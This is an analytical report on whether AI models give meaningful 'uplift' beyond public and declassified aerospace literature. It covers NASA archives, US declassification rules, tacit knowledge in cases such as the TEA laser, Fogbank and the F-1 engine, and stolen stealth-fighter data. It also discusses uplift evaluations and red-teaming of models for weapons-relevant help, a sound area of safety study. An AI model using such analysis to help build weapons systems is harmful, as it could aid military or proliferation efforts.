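# How much AI models add to public and declassified aerospace engineering knowledge

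## What is public in aerospace engineering, and what uplift means

Aerospace engineering is the design, building and testing of machines that fly, from gliders to spacecraft. Much of what aerospace engineers know is public. It appears in textbooks, in research that government agencies have published for over a century, and in files released from formerly secret government programmes. Most of this material is dual-use, meaning useful for both civil and military purposes. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, can now search, explain and combine it on request. The question is how much this adds to what people could already learn from the public sources.

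An AI model can add something even when anyone could already read the reports, because having access to a document is different from being able to use it. The size of that difference is an empirical question, and it depends a good deal on who is reading.

### What is on the shelf

In this report, "open literature" means technical material that anyone may lawfully obtain. One of its largest collections is NASA's public server. According to NASA's *About the STI Repository*, the server dates from 1994 and combines NASA's own output with the reports of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which NASA replaced in 1958. It includes formal reports, conference papers, patents and technical videos from agency staff, contractors and grant holders. NASA makes these reports public because sharing research results is part of its job.

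NASA's public collection has gaps. The US government's data catalogue entry, *NASA Technical Reports Server (NTRS)* (2018), lists over 500,000 citations but only some 200,000 full-text documents, so a large share of the entries lead only to a description. The oldest reports seem to be the most fully available. A Rutgers University Libraries guide, *NASA Technical Reports Server (NTRS)*, lists the main NACA series from 1917 to 1958 as available in full text, but only "some" of the later NASA reports. NASA reserves its complete collection, with more than 4.4 million catalogue records, for its own civil servants and contractors.

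Open literature also includes textbooks, theses and patents. Publishers sell textbooks, and universities place doctoral and master's theses in their libraries, usually as a condition of the degree. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for describing the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the state publishes the description. Foreign work reached the United States through translation (many of the NACA's Technical Memoranda are English versions of European papers) and through exchange agreements, of which NASA's documentation centre managed over 600 between 1961 and 1981.

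Open-source flight software is a newer addition to the public material. This code estimates where a vehicle is and steers and stabilises it. Hobbyists, universities and companies post it online under licences that let anyone copy and change it. Unlike the other public material, it can carry out a method rather than only describe it, at least on the vehicle its writers had in mind.

It is hard to establish whether a given model was trained on all this material. Puscas explains in *Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that most training text comes from public internet archives, but the exact composition of the data sets remains largely unknown. NASA's server lets other computers collect its catalogue records in bulk, so it would be surprising if developers had missed it, but nobody outside a developer can confirm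 that any particular report was included. Whether a report was in the training data matters less than it once did, because a model with a search tool can fetch documents it wasn't trained on.

### How secret files become public

The last kind of open literature is the declassified programme file, a once-secret record that the government holding it has released. The American rules serve as an example here, and other countries have their own.

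The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes three levels of classification, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage officials would expect from a leak. Executive Order 13526, whose text the office publishes, sets the rules for classifying and declassifying information. The order was signed in 2009, and the regulations in eCFR's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), in the version current to July 2026, still cite it as their authority.

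The order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, which helps keep a good deal of fluid mechanics and materials science public. Classified records become public mainly through automatic declassification. Those of permanent historical value lose their classification at the end of their 25th year, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless an agency head exempts specific information. Two of the nine grounds for exemption bear directly on aerospace. One protects information that would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction, and the other protects information whose release would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon system. Most exemptions expire by year 50. Individuals can also ask an agency to review a document sooner if they can describe it well enough for staff to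 find it.

Released documents are often incomplete. The Code of Federal Regulations (2009) defines redaction as "the removal of exempted information from copies of a document". The removed information tends to be what a reviewer thought still mattered.

infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017) reports that US agencies reviewed about 102 million pages in fiscal year 2016 and declassified about 44 million, or 43 percent. Those figures are a decade old and cover the whole government, with no separate count for aerospace. Page counts can also overstate how much important material has been released. David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, a review of the declassification programme for archivists, found that relatively few high-level records had reached the public.

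Releasing a document does not necessarily put it online. The oversight office told the president in 2025 that much of the government's information still exists only on paper, where search engines and AI models cannot read it. This may change, partly through AI. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes briefings on machine-learning tests for declassification review and a demonstration at the Central Intelligence Agency of tools that speed up its release work. If such tools succeed, more material will become public.

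### Why civil and military engineering overlap

The same aerodynamics apply to civil and military aircraft. Airliner designers want low drag, a light structure that survives tens of thousands of flights, and engines that rarely fail. Designers of military transports want nearly the same things, and air forces routinely buy tankers and patrol aircraft built on airliner airframes.

Satellites show the same overlap. A weather satellite and a reconnaissance satellite must both survive launch, keep their electronics within a temperature range, generate power and point in the right direction. They often ride on the same rockets, and many early space launchers were converted ballistic missiles. The software overlaps too. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that American missile-warning satellites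 and Navy warships run operating systems derived from Linux, the free system that also runs most web servers. It reports that over 96 percent of civil and military codebases contain open-source software.

A student club building hobby rockets works with the same laws of motion as a national launch programme and faces the same broad questions of stability, structural strength and safe recovery. Its rocket differs from a military one in size, performance and purpose, carries no weapon and usually has no steering. Some knowledge is specifically military (warheads, evading radar, surviving enemy interference), but there is fairly little of it compared with what all rockets have in common.

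This makes AI models awkward to assess. An airliner designer, a graduate student and a missile engineer might all ask the same question about vibration in a thin wing, and the correct answer is the same for all three.

### What uplift is, and two things it is not

Uplift is the difference between what a person or group achieves with AI and what they would achieve with the other tools available to them. The result without AI is the baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to harmful tasks and includes open-source documents, search engines and ordinary software in the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, between what a non-expert can do with a model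 and what they can do with public tools alone.

Under this definition, the library is part of the baseline, so access to a public report does not count as uplift. A model may still add something in other ways, most likely through synthesis, which means finding, checking and combining scattered material into an answer or design that no single source contains. A person with enough time and training can do this without AI, and it is not yet clear how much of that time and training a model replaces.

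Uplift differs from a model's capability, which is what the model can do by itself, though people often confuse the two. As an invented example, suppose a model working alone solves eight out of ten design problems. Novices solve one with textbooks and a search engine, and four with the model. They fall short of eight because they ask poor questions and accept some wrong answers. Engineers solve nine either way, but the model cuts their time from five days to two. The model's capability is eight problems in both cases. Its uplift, which a test of the model alone would not measure, is three more problems for novices and three days saved for engineers.

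The published evidence has this problem. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports tests of what models can do on simulated military tasks and states that the tests do not measure uplift directly. Such results are still useful, because a model that fails a task outright is unlikely to help anyone much with it, while one that succeeds might. But showing that people can do something with the model that they could not do before requires separate evidence.

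People also confuse uplift with the danger of the information itself. A model that repeats a hazardous document can add almost nothing, because the user already had the document. Explaining an obsolete unit or pointing out that two reports define the same symbol differently reveals nothing dangerous, yet it might save a struggling reader a month. So a reviewer who grades a model's answers one at a time for sensitive content isn't measuring uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same complaint about red-teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into harmful output. Red-teamers usually stop once the output appears, and rarely check what a motivated person could have managed with a web search.

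### Three kinds of user

How much AI adds depends on the user's baseline, and baselines vary widely. A novice has no engineering training and no colleagues to ask. A trained engineer has a degree and some years of practice but may be working alone or outside their speciality. A state programme has staff, money, laboratories, test sites and usually its own secret archives.

Novices have the most room to improve because they start with almost no ability to do serious aerospace tasks. A model can supply vocabulary, explain a method and suggest what to read next. But novices are also the users least able to notice a wrong answer, and they lack the tacit knowledge, gained only through practice, to turn a right one into working hardware. A model could therefore greatly improve a novice's written answers while only slightly improving their ability to build hardware.

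Trained engineers probably gain mainly time and breadth from a model. They already know what to search for and can judge what they find, but they often lack knowledge of neighbouring disciplines. A structures specialist, for example, may know little about control software. If a model can supply that knowledge, a small team could attempt work that used to need a larger one. Trained engineers can also catch many of the model's errors, so they may be the most important of the three cases in aerospace.

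A state programme gains least from explanation because it already has people who can explain things. Anthropic suggests that state programmes are limited by the number of engineers and analysts they can employ, so AI would amplify their existing work, while low-resource groups would gain expertise they lacked. The company expects both to remain short of materials in many cases. This is a reasonable interpretation of capability tests, not a measurement of either group. A modest percentage gain for a state could still matter more to the world than a tenfold gain for a novice who never builds a working aircraft or rocket.

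Most existing commitments concern novices. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and a comparable pledge from Anthropic about individuals and CBRN weapons. But Gupta and colleagues found that existing evaluations define "non-expert" differently and use different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare.

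### Why biology and cyber came first

Aerospace has received much less of this attention. The chapter on malicious uses in Puscas's primer covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. CSIS describes a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The fears in that dispute centre on software vulnerabilities and on chemical and biological weapons. Governments have had similar priorities. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mainly about cybersecurity, and the classified testing process that the White House ordered for advanced models focuses on their cyber capabilities. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, is a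 human uplift study dedicated to cyber. None of these works reports a comparable trial in aerospace engineering.

Part of the reason is that an aerospace experiment in which participants built and tested hardware would need a workshop, a test site and months of their time. By contrast, a cyber experiment can run entirely on a computer, and a biology experiment can use harmless organisms on a laboratory bench.

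In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that a fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons has drawn attention away from military uses of AI that already exist, such as choosing targets. They say fear of those weapons led policymakers towards limits on the computing power used in training and on the release of model weights. Such limits miss smaller models that armed forces adapt for a particular job, and almost no model of the time reached the American computing threshold.

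The argument only partly supports studying aerospace. Khlaaf and colleagues are concerned about the neglect of surveillance and targeting built on personal data, which involve little engineering knowledge. Their evidence that policy documents concentrated on CBRN is also stronger than their evidence that this focus displaced other work. Attention to one danger can produce methods and staff that are later used to study another, and uplift measurement seems to be an example.

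There is also a serious case for the priority, based on scale. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond the place of release, and a nuclear weapon can destroy a city, while a conventional weapon does most of its damage where it lands. If testers can afford only a few expensive studies, they have reason to start where a single missed warning could lead to the most deaths. US secrecy law makes a similar distinction. Under Executive Order 13526, the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction may stay classified beyond 50 years, while the exemption for advanced technology in other weapons normally ends by then. Conventional aerospace projects also need materials, factories and test sites, which give governments other opportunities to intervene.

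But this argument is about the severity of harm, not uplift. CSIS cites red-team exercises on biological weapons in which teams with a language model did about as well as teams without one. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it does show that AI need not add the most in the field where the danger is worst. Conventional weapons are also the ones people use, and Anthropic points out that most modern conflict takes place outside biology and cyber. Severity seems a good reason to rank mass-casualty weapons first, but a much weaker reason to leave aerospace almost unmeasured, since the first few careful studies in a neglected field would probably teach more than another study in a crowded one.

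## Why published documents are hard to turn into a working system

Turning public documents into a working aircraft, rocket or engine takes five steps. The builder has to find the documents, check and reconcile them, fill the gaps by analysis, build the hardware, and then test it and correct whatever goes wrong. In practice, builders move back and forth between the steps (after a failed test, they usually return to the documents), but it helps to consider the steps separately because each goes wrong in a different way.

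A person can do the first three steps at a desk, but needs a workshop and somewhere to test for the last two. How far they can get with public knowledge depends mostly on what those last two steps require, and on whether anyone could have written it down.

### Finding the documents

Public material is scattered, and much of it isn't online. The thesis that answers a question may be in a distant university library, under a title that doesn't mention the topic. Vocabulary also changes, so a search for the modern name of an effect will miss reports written before the name existed. A novice may not even know the modern name.

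Chuck Hansen, an American researcher, probably found and checked documents more thoroughly than anyone, though on nuclear weapons rather than aircraft. Over 30 years he used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies, to build the world's largest private collection of unclassified documents on how the United States developed atomic and thermonuclear weapons. He published a book from it in 1988 and a much larger compilation on compact disc in 1995. The National Security Archive at George Washington University has housed the papers since his death in 2003. The work took most of a career, even though Hansen was writing history and never set out to build anything.

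Not everyone would need thirty years, though. Some of that time must have gone on waiting for agencies to reply, and Hansen started long before the web. Anyone who buys his disc also starts roughly where he finished, so the effort needed in any given field depends a good deal on whether someone has already assembled the scattered record. Textbook authors have done this for the general principles of flight, but the next person to read up on a particular abandoned programme may well be the first to try.

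### Checking them and filling the gaps

Documents contradict each other for many reasons. A report may describe a version of the machine that the programme later dropped, or give an early estimate that a later report replaced without comment. A typing error in one table can survive for decades because other authors copy it. In declassified files, a reviewer may have removed the passage that would settle a question. When two figures conflict, it can be impossible to tell whether one is wrong or both are correct for different versions.

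Figures can also conflict when all of them are correct. Engineers usually express drag as a coefficient, the drag force divided by the pressure of the oncoming air and by some area of the vehicle, but authors choose different areas. For a hypothetical light aircraft with 20 square metres of wing and 2 square metres of frontal area, an author who divides by wing area might report a drag coefficient of 0.02, and one who divides by frontal area would then report 0.2 for the same drag. Engine figures also depend on the air temperature and pressure the author assumed, and "pound" can mean a mass or a force. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software produced figures in pound-force units while another team's software expected metric ones. Those teams could have checked with each other, but someone reading reports from the 1960s often has nobody to ask.

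Published documents also cover successes more fully than failures. Hansen found that early American nuclear tests had gone less well than officials claimed. Some bombs failed, and others produced larger or smaller explosions than their designers had expected or the government had announced. A reader who relied on the announcements would have overrated some designs. Most engineering failures are less dramatic and tend to be recorded only in an internal memo or not at all, so the next builder can spend months on an idea that somebody else has already abandoned.

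Even a complete and correct set of reports would leave gaps, mostly at the interfaces between parts of a machine. Research groups and contractors usually work on one subsystem at a time, such as a wing, a pump or a control method, and publish on that. The documents that specify how the subsystems fit together cover bolt positions, electrical signals, heat, vibration and timing. They are long and specific to one vehicle, so journal editors don't want them, and companies treat them as proprietary.

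The builder therefore has to work out the interfaces by calculation and simulation. Trained engineers do this all the time, but an error in one part can affect others. If they underestimate the weight of one component, the structure that carries it will be too weak, and strengthening it adds more weight, which requires more lift and power. Analysis can also miss a problem altogether. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes a problem with the American F/A-18 fighter that computer methods failed to predict and did little to help solve. The contractor had to rely on extensive ground and flight tests and on its designers' informal know-how. Simulation has improved a great deal since the F/A-18's development, so the case is better evidence that any calculation needs checking against a real machine than of the limits of today's software.

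### Building, testing and what nobody wrote down

A drawing gives a part's shape, material and tolerances. It usually leaves out how the machinist held the metal to stop it flexing, which weld came first to keep the frame from warping, or what the fitter did when two parts didn't fit together. People in the workshop had no reason to record these things because everyone there knew them.

Testing exposes mistakes from all the earlier steps at once, and it is much better at showing that something is wrong than at showing what. It is also expensive. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), Gilli and Gilli's summary of their argument in The Washington Post, cites an estimate by engineers on the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, that the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost. At that rate, each percent of the work in that final stage cost,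 on average, six times as much as each percent before it.

Much of what is missing at these two steps is tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, credits the idea to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride cannot explain how they keep the bicycle upright, and a beginner who has read an accurate explanation will still fall off.

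Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If somebody could write the knowledge down but nobody has, a better manual, a patient interviewer or perhaps an AI model that helps with troubleshooting would solve the problem, but if nobody can, documents will always fall short, however many of them governments release.

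### The laboratories that copied a laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the best-known study of this problem, followed the spread among physicists of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until early 1970. British physicists who wanted one were then in much the same position as readers of newly declassified papers, except that they could telephone the inventors.

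In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five laboratories in North America. The laser made a good test case because it was easy to tell whether one worked. It was also fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built one before could make the simpler version in a few days.

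Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using internal reports and unpublished drafts as well as journal articles. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone from one, and many needed more than one visit. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge Collins traced involved a person moving for a long period. Two people told him of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the particulars but had never built the device. A British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed, and they gave up after being unable to work out why.

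Some of this was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove its authors have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Visitors to other laboratories got honest answers but no hints about what else to ask.

But the laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand them either. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found the shapes impossible to make, and Collins thought it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another laboratory's laser worked perfectly well with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, as did an American one with electrodes made from lengths of aluminium banister rail.

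In a *Physics Today* Q&A many years later, Collins gave an example of what a visit could teach. The circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show distance, so someone working from it alone would naturally stand a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. A person who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

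That example somewhat weakens the idea that such knowledge cannot be put into words, because "keep this wire short" is easy to write. Nobody had written it because nobody had noticed that the length mattered. Collins holds the stronger view that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state in full. For example, a pupil learning algebra somehow knows that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in print, and no list of rules would cover every such case. Collins may be right, but much of what held up the laser builders looks like ordinary omissions that a thorough author could repair. One later article did include scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. Collins published before he knew how that attempt turned out.

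Collins thought the laser field was probably unusually well suited to making his point, because it was new and the physicists had not picked up its tricks as students. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. His later study of a measurement on sapphire crystals suggests that the problem isn't confined to lasers. Russian physicists made the measurement about 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat it, in the summer of 1999. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

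### Could a weapon be forgotten?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, took the idea much further. They drew on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. If all design work stopped and the old designers trained no successors, the weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, and a later programme would be partly reinventing them rather than simply copying them.

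In a summary of their history for The Independent, the two sociologists wrote that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the first atomic bomb, expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

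This shows that the engineering effort was large, but not necessarily that it depended on tacit knowledge, since thousands of people can spend years producing knowledge that fits quite well into reports. The recollections also come from people with some reason to think their experience is irreplaceable. Reinventing something known to be possible is also easier than inventing it. The usual counterexample to the argument for tacit knowledge is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which young physicists worked on a bomb design from public sources. It seems safest to treat tacit knowledge as one requirement among several. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* opens with a list of requirements, which he calls incomplete, that includes nuclear material, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, money, test sites, and institutions able to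 manage a large construction project.

At least one government has forgotten how to make something it had made before. In the 1990s the United States began to refurbish the nuclear warheads of its Trident missiles and found that it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. Gilli and Gilli quote a government audit that found few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The programme eventually succeeded in making the material again, but this took about a decade. Gilli and Gilli put the cost at over $90 million in their journal article and at $69 million in their newspaper piece. An outsider working from only the published part of the surviving records would have been considerably worse off than the government, which owned all of those records and had made the material before.

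### NASA takes apart its own engine

The F-1 was the main engine of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon. In 2012 and 2013, while NASA was planning a new heavy rocket, a group of young engineers at its Marshall Space Flight Center studied surviving F-1s. Their conditions were close to ideal, because the documents they were reading came from their own agency and described an engine that had worked.

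The team still needed the hardware. According to Space.com's *Blast from the Past*, they took a gas generator, the component that drives the engine's fuel pumps, from an F-1 in storage at Marshall and another from the Smithsonian's air and space museum. They restored the parts and fired them in tests that included a 20-second run in January 2013. According to a NASA release on SpaceRef, the engineers also scanned the old parts to produce 3D computer drawings, and made some new ones by selective laser melting, a form of metal 3D printing.

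3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F-1 engine* reports that NASA scanned the engine because the blueprints were incomplete, the engine had more than 400 major parts, and NASA worried about putting it back together correctly after taking it apart. The scans were meant to show how the engine had actually been built, which the drawings did not fully record. 3D Systems was selling the scanning, so it had an interest in making the paper record look poor. But engineers with complete, reliable drawings would have had much less need to measure the parts one by one.

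Even a complete archive would have lacked some of what the engineers wanted to know, because nobody had documented it. NASA says that its modern instruments recorded test data that nobody had recorded in the 1960s, in a form better suited to computer models.

The F-1 study doesn't show how long it would take to rebuild the engine from paper, because the team wasn't trying to do that. They wanted performance data and cheaper ways of making parts. They got results with real components on the bench, which is more encouraging for someone who has an old engine to take apart than for someone who has only reports about it.

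### Stolen plans and stealth fighters

Public documents are the ones that governments and companies were willing to release. A stricter test is whether a rich and determined state can build a working machine after obtaining the documents they withheld. If it still struggles, someone working on the same machine from public papers should struggle more.

This is roughly the case Gilli and Gilli make. In a newspaper piece, they repeat an outside estimate that China had stolen over 50 terabytes of data on American stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines in about 15 years. China also had rapid economic growth, foreign investment and joint ventures with Western companies. Yet they judge that China's stealth fighter programme, 20 years after its launch, had still not matched the American F-22. Imperial Germany took three to five years to copy the Dreadnought, the most advanced British battleship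 of its day, even though German naval leaders ignored intelligence about the ship and held back research on some of its technology.

Their explanation is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Problems often arise between components rather than inside them, so the number of possible pairs is a rough guide to complexity. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* components, or about 45,000 for 300 components and about 45 billion for 300,000. The components in most pairs never affect each other, but someone has to find the pairs that do interact. Software has grown even faster, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

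The need for high reliability makes published documents even harder to turn into a working system. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. The risk of failure also grows with the number of parts. If a machine needs 1,000 parts to work and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing, the machine has only about a 37 percent chance of working.

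To use another country's plans, a country therefore needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, which is the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and past experience required to make sense of foreign technology. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to cut them. It also obtained plans of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, but its metallurgy wasn't good enough to reproduce the design. The knowledge is also spread across too many people for any one of them to take all of it elsewhere. A team of 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35.

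The argument rests on only two cases, and battleships and stealth fighters differ in many ways besides complexity. Gilli and Gilli also set a very high standard by asking whether China equalled the best fighter in the world, when an imitator might be satisfied with a worse one. *Correspondence*, by Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), continued the debate in the same journal. Gilli and Gilli had already quoted Horowitz's warning that overlap with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable". The case study stops in 2018, so it can show that the thefts did not produce a quick copy, but not how long the gap will last.

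Other observers gave stolen technology more credit. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributed China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing together with foreign technology, some of it bought and some stolen. Both accounts still treat foreign information as useful to a country that can already manufacture well, and Gilli and Gilli say that stolen data helps most when the thief is "almost there", with only a few problems left to solve. If the same is true of public documents, they are most useful to the people who already know the most.

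### When the missing knowledge can be replaced

People who lack tacit knowledge can acquire it by trial and error, hire someone who has it, or buy parts and machines that make it unnecessary. How well each of these works depends on what they are building.

Trial and error works when tests are quick, cheap and easy to interpret. Suppose a design has 20 hidden faults and each test reveals one. If each test takes a weekend and breaks a few parts, the builder finds them all in about five months. If each test takes three months to prepare, finding them all takes five years, and the money may run out first. Small drones are close to the first case, because a crash costs little and the builder can fly again within days.

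Large jet engines are harder to get working than the three-month case. They have to run for thousands of hours, and some faults, such as slow cracking in the hottest parts, appear only after long use. A failed test can also destroy both the engine and the evidence of what went wrong. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that the engine China was developing for its most advanced fighter had exploded during ground tests, and that Chinese engineers did not appear to have found a solution. CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* says that the countries which make jet engines took decades to build their design and manufacturing expertise. In *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter*, Sirrs looked at earlier fighter projects in Argentina, Egypt and India, and also expected engines to hold China back.

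A programme can bypass the documents by hiring people who already have the knowledge. In Collins's laser study, a third of the knowledge moved this way, and governments feared such hiring after the Soviet collapse left weapons scientists without work. Hiring suits systems that a few people can fully understand, such as a small rocket or a simple satellite. In a modern fighter programme, even an outstanding engineer knows only part of the system. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who led the design of some of the most advanced aircraft of his time at Lockheed, thought the shape of the F-117 would never fly. It could not have flown without its flight software, which drew on more than 20 years of other people's work. A recruit to a jet engine programme might solve one stubborn problem but would still need the suppliers, furnaces and test stands that their old employer had. Someone building a small drone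 hardly needs to hire anyone, because hobbyists answer each other's questions online for free.

Commodity parts change the problem more than either of these. A person who buys an electric motor benefits from its manufacturer's practical experience without having to acquire it. Small drones consist largely of such parts: motors, batteries, radios, cameras, and a circuit board that runs open-source flight software. Companies that want customers also have to publish how their products connect to other parts, which solves much of the interface problem. The remaining work is mostly assembly and adjustment, which a patient amateur can learn.

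How hard a drone is to build depends on its size and performance. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli argue that advanced unmanned aircraft need years of development and exhaustive testing, because very small imperfections can cause them to fail or expose them to enemy countermeasures. A builder cannot simply buy the parts that give such an aircraft its advantage. For a large jet engine, bolts, bearings and some of the electronics are for sale, but only a handful of firms have the turbine blades and the knowledge to make them.

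Computer-controlled manufacture falls somewhere in between. A program that guides a cutting tool or a metal printer records some of what a skilled machinist used to do by hand, and anyone with the same machine and material can run it again. NASA printed replacement F-1 parts without recovering every skill of the 1960s workshop. After testing them, NASA warned that much was still unknown about making printed engine parts reliable enough for rockets that carry people. Launch companies have since flown many printed parts, so the warning is dated, but those companies also have test stands and specialists who can recognize a bad print. A badly printed drone frame can be printed again. A turbine blade is harder to reproduce because the file holds only its shape, and its life depends at least as much on the metal's internal structure, which manufacturers control through heat treatment, inspection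 and what they learned from rejected batches.

The boundary also moves over time. Model aircraft enthusiasts can now buy small, ready-made turbine engines and fly a jet without knowing how to build one, but this doesn't bring them any closer to making an airliner's engine.

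## What AI synthesis can add at each step

Public documents can together contain knowledge that none of their authors had. If one group has shown that A affects B, and another that B affects C, someone who reads both may suspect that A affects C, even though nobody has written it down. People made discoveries this way long before AI models, and their experience gives some idea of how much a model could add.

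### Fish oil and cold fingers

The best-known example comes from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical articles that did not cite each other. One set reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other effects. The other described Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, and linked it to overly viscous blood. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), no earlier publication had directly connected the two.

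Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". He did not practice medicine, but he later found a similar link between magnesium and migraine, as Bekhuis (2006) recounts in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil against olive oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's (*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, 1989). Among patients with no underlying disease, the doctors could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit. Swanson cited an early report of the trial as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). His reading had produced a hypothesis worth testing,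 but not an established treatment, because the trial was small and a later pooled analysis of complementary treatments for Raynaud's found no significant benefit from the nutritional supplements it covered.

Generating connections like this is also much easier than choosing between them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked indirect links to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate topics they shared. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a different statistical measure put it 1,512th. At an hour per candidate, a researcher working down the better list would have needed about six months of full-time work to reach fish oil. These programs only compared how often terms occurred together, and a modern language model can probably discard many of the absurd candidates. But it can also write a persuasive case for many of the wrong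 ones, and somebody still has to decide which to test.

### A Soviet book about radio waves

The most famous aerospace example is the American stealth aircraft. Ufimtsev's *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962) is a Soviet book for physicists, radio engineers and advanced students on how radio waves scatter from solid objects. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971, and the translation's title page reads "Approved for public release". *Physical theory of diffraction*, a page by the engineering society IEEE, says the theory played a central role at the Skunk Works, Lockheed's division for secret aircraft, by helping engineers predict how strongly a shape would reflect radar.

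According to *Pytor Ufimtsev*, a page on a personal website, Lockheed radar specialist Denys Overholser read the translation and turned the theory into a computer program within months. The Soviet Union had Ufimtsev himself but almost entirely ignored his work, according to the same page.

Lockheed needed much more than the book. Its engineers measured models on outdoor radar ranges to check their calculations of the reflections, and then had to make a very awkward shape fly. The company already had the radar specialists, aircraft designers and workshops to do this.

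An AI model could have shortened the nine years between the Soviet edition and the English translation, since models can now translate a technical book in minutes. But many Americans had the translation and did little with it. We Are The Mighty's *Did you know a Soviet physicist is behind all of America's stealth*, a popular account, says that many scientists either added the work to their own research or moved on, while one team at Lockheed saw that it could be groundbreaking. That team had a problem the book could help with and someone able to recognize this. A model can help a reader who asks the right question, but in this case knowing what to ask was a large part of the expertise.

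Both stories also come from a biased sample. People retell the connections that worked, and nobody knows how many equally promising ones led nowhere.

### Finding, translating and summarising

A model's most obvious use is finding documents. It can suggest older names for a modern idea, search in several languages and summarise a long report so the reader can decide whether to open it. Research agents, AI systems that plan and run many searches before answering, can do much of this without further instructions.

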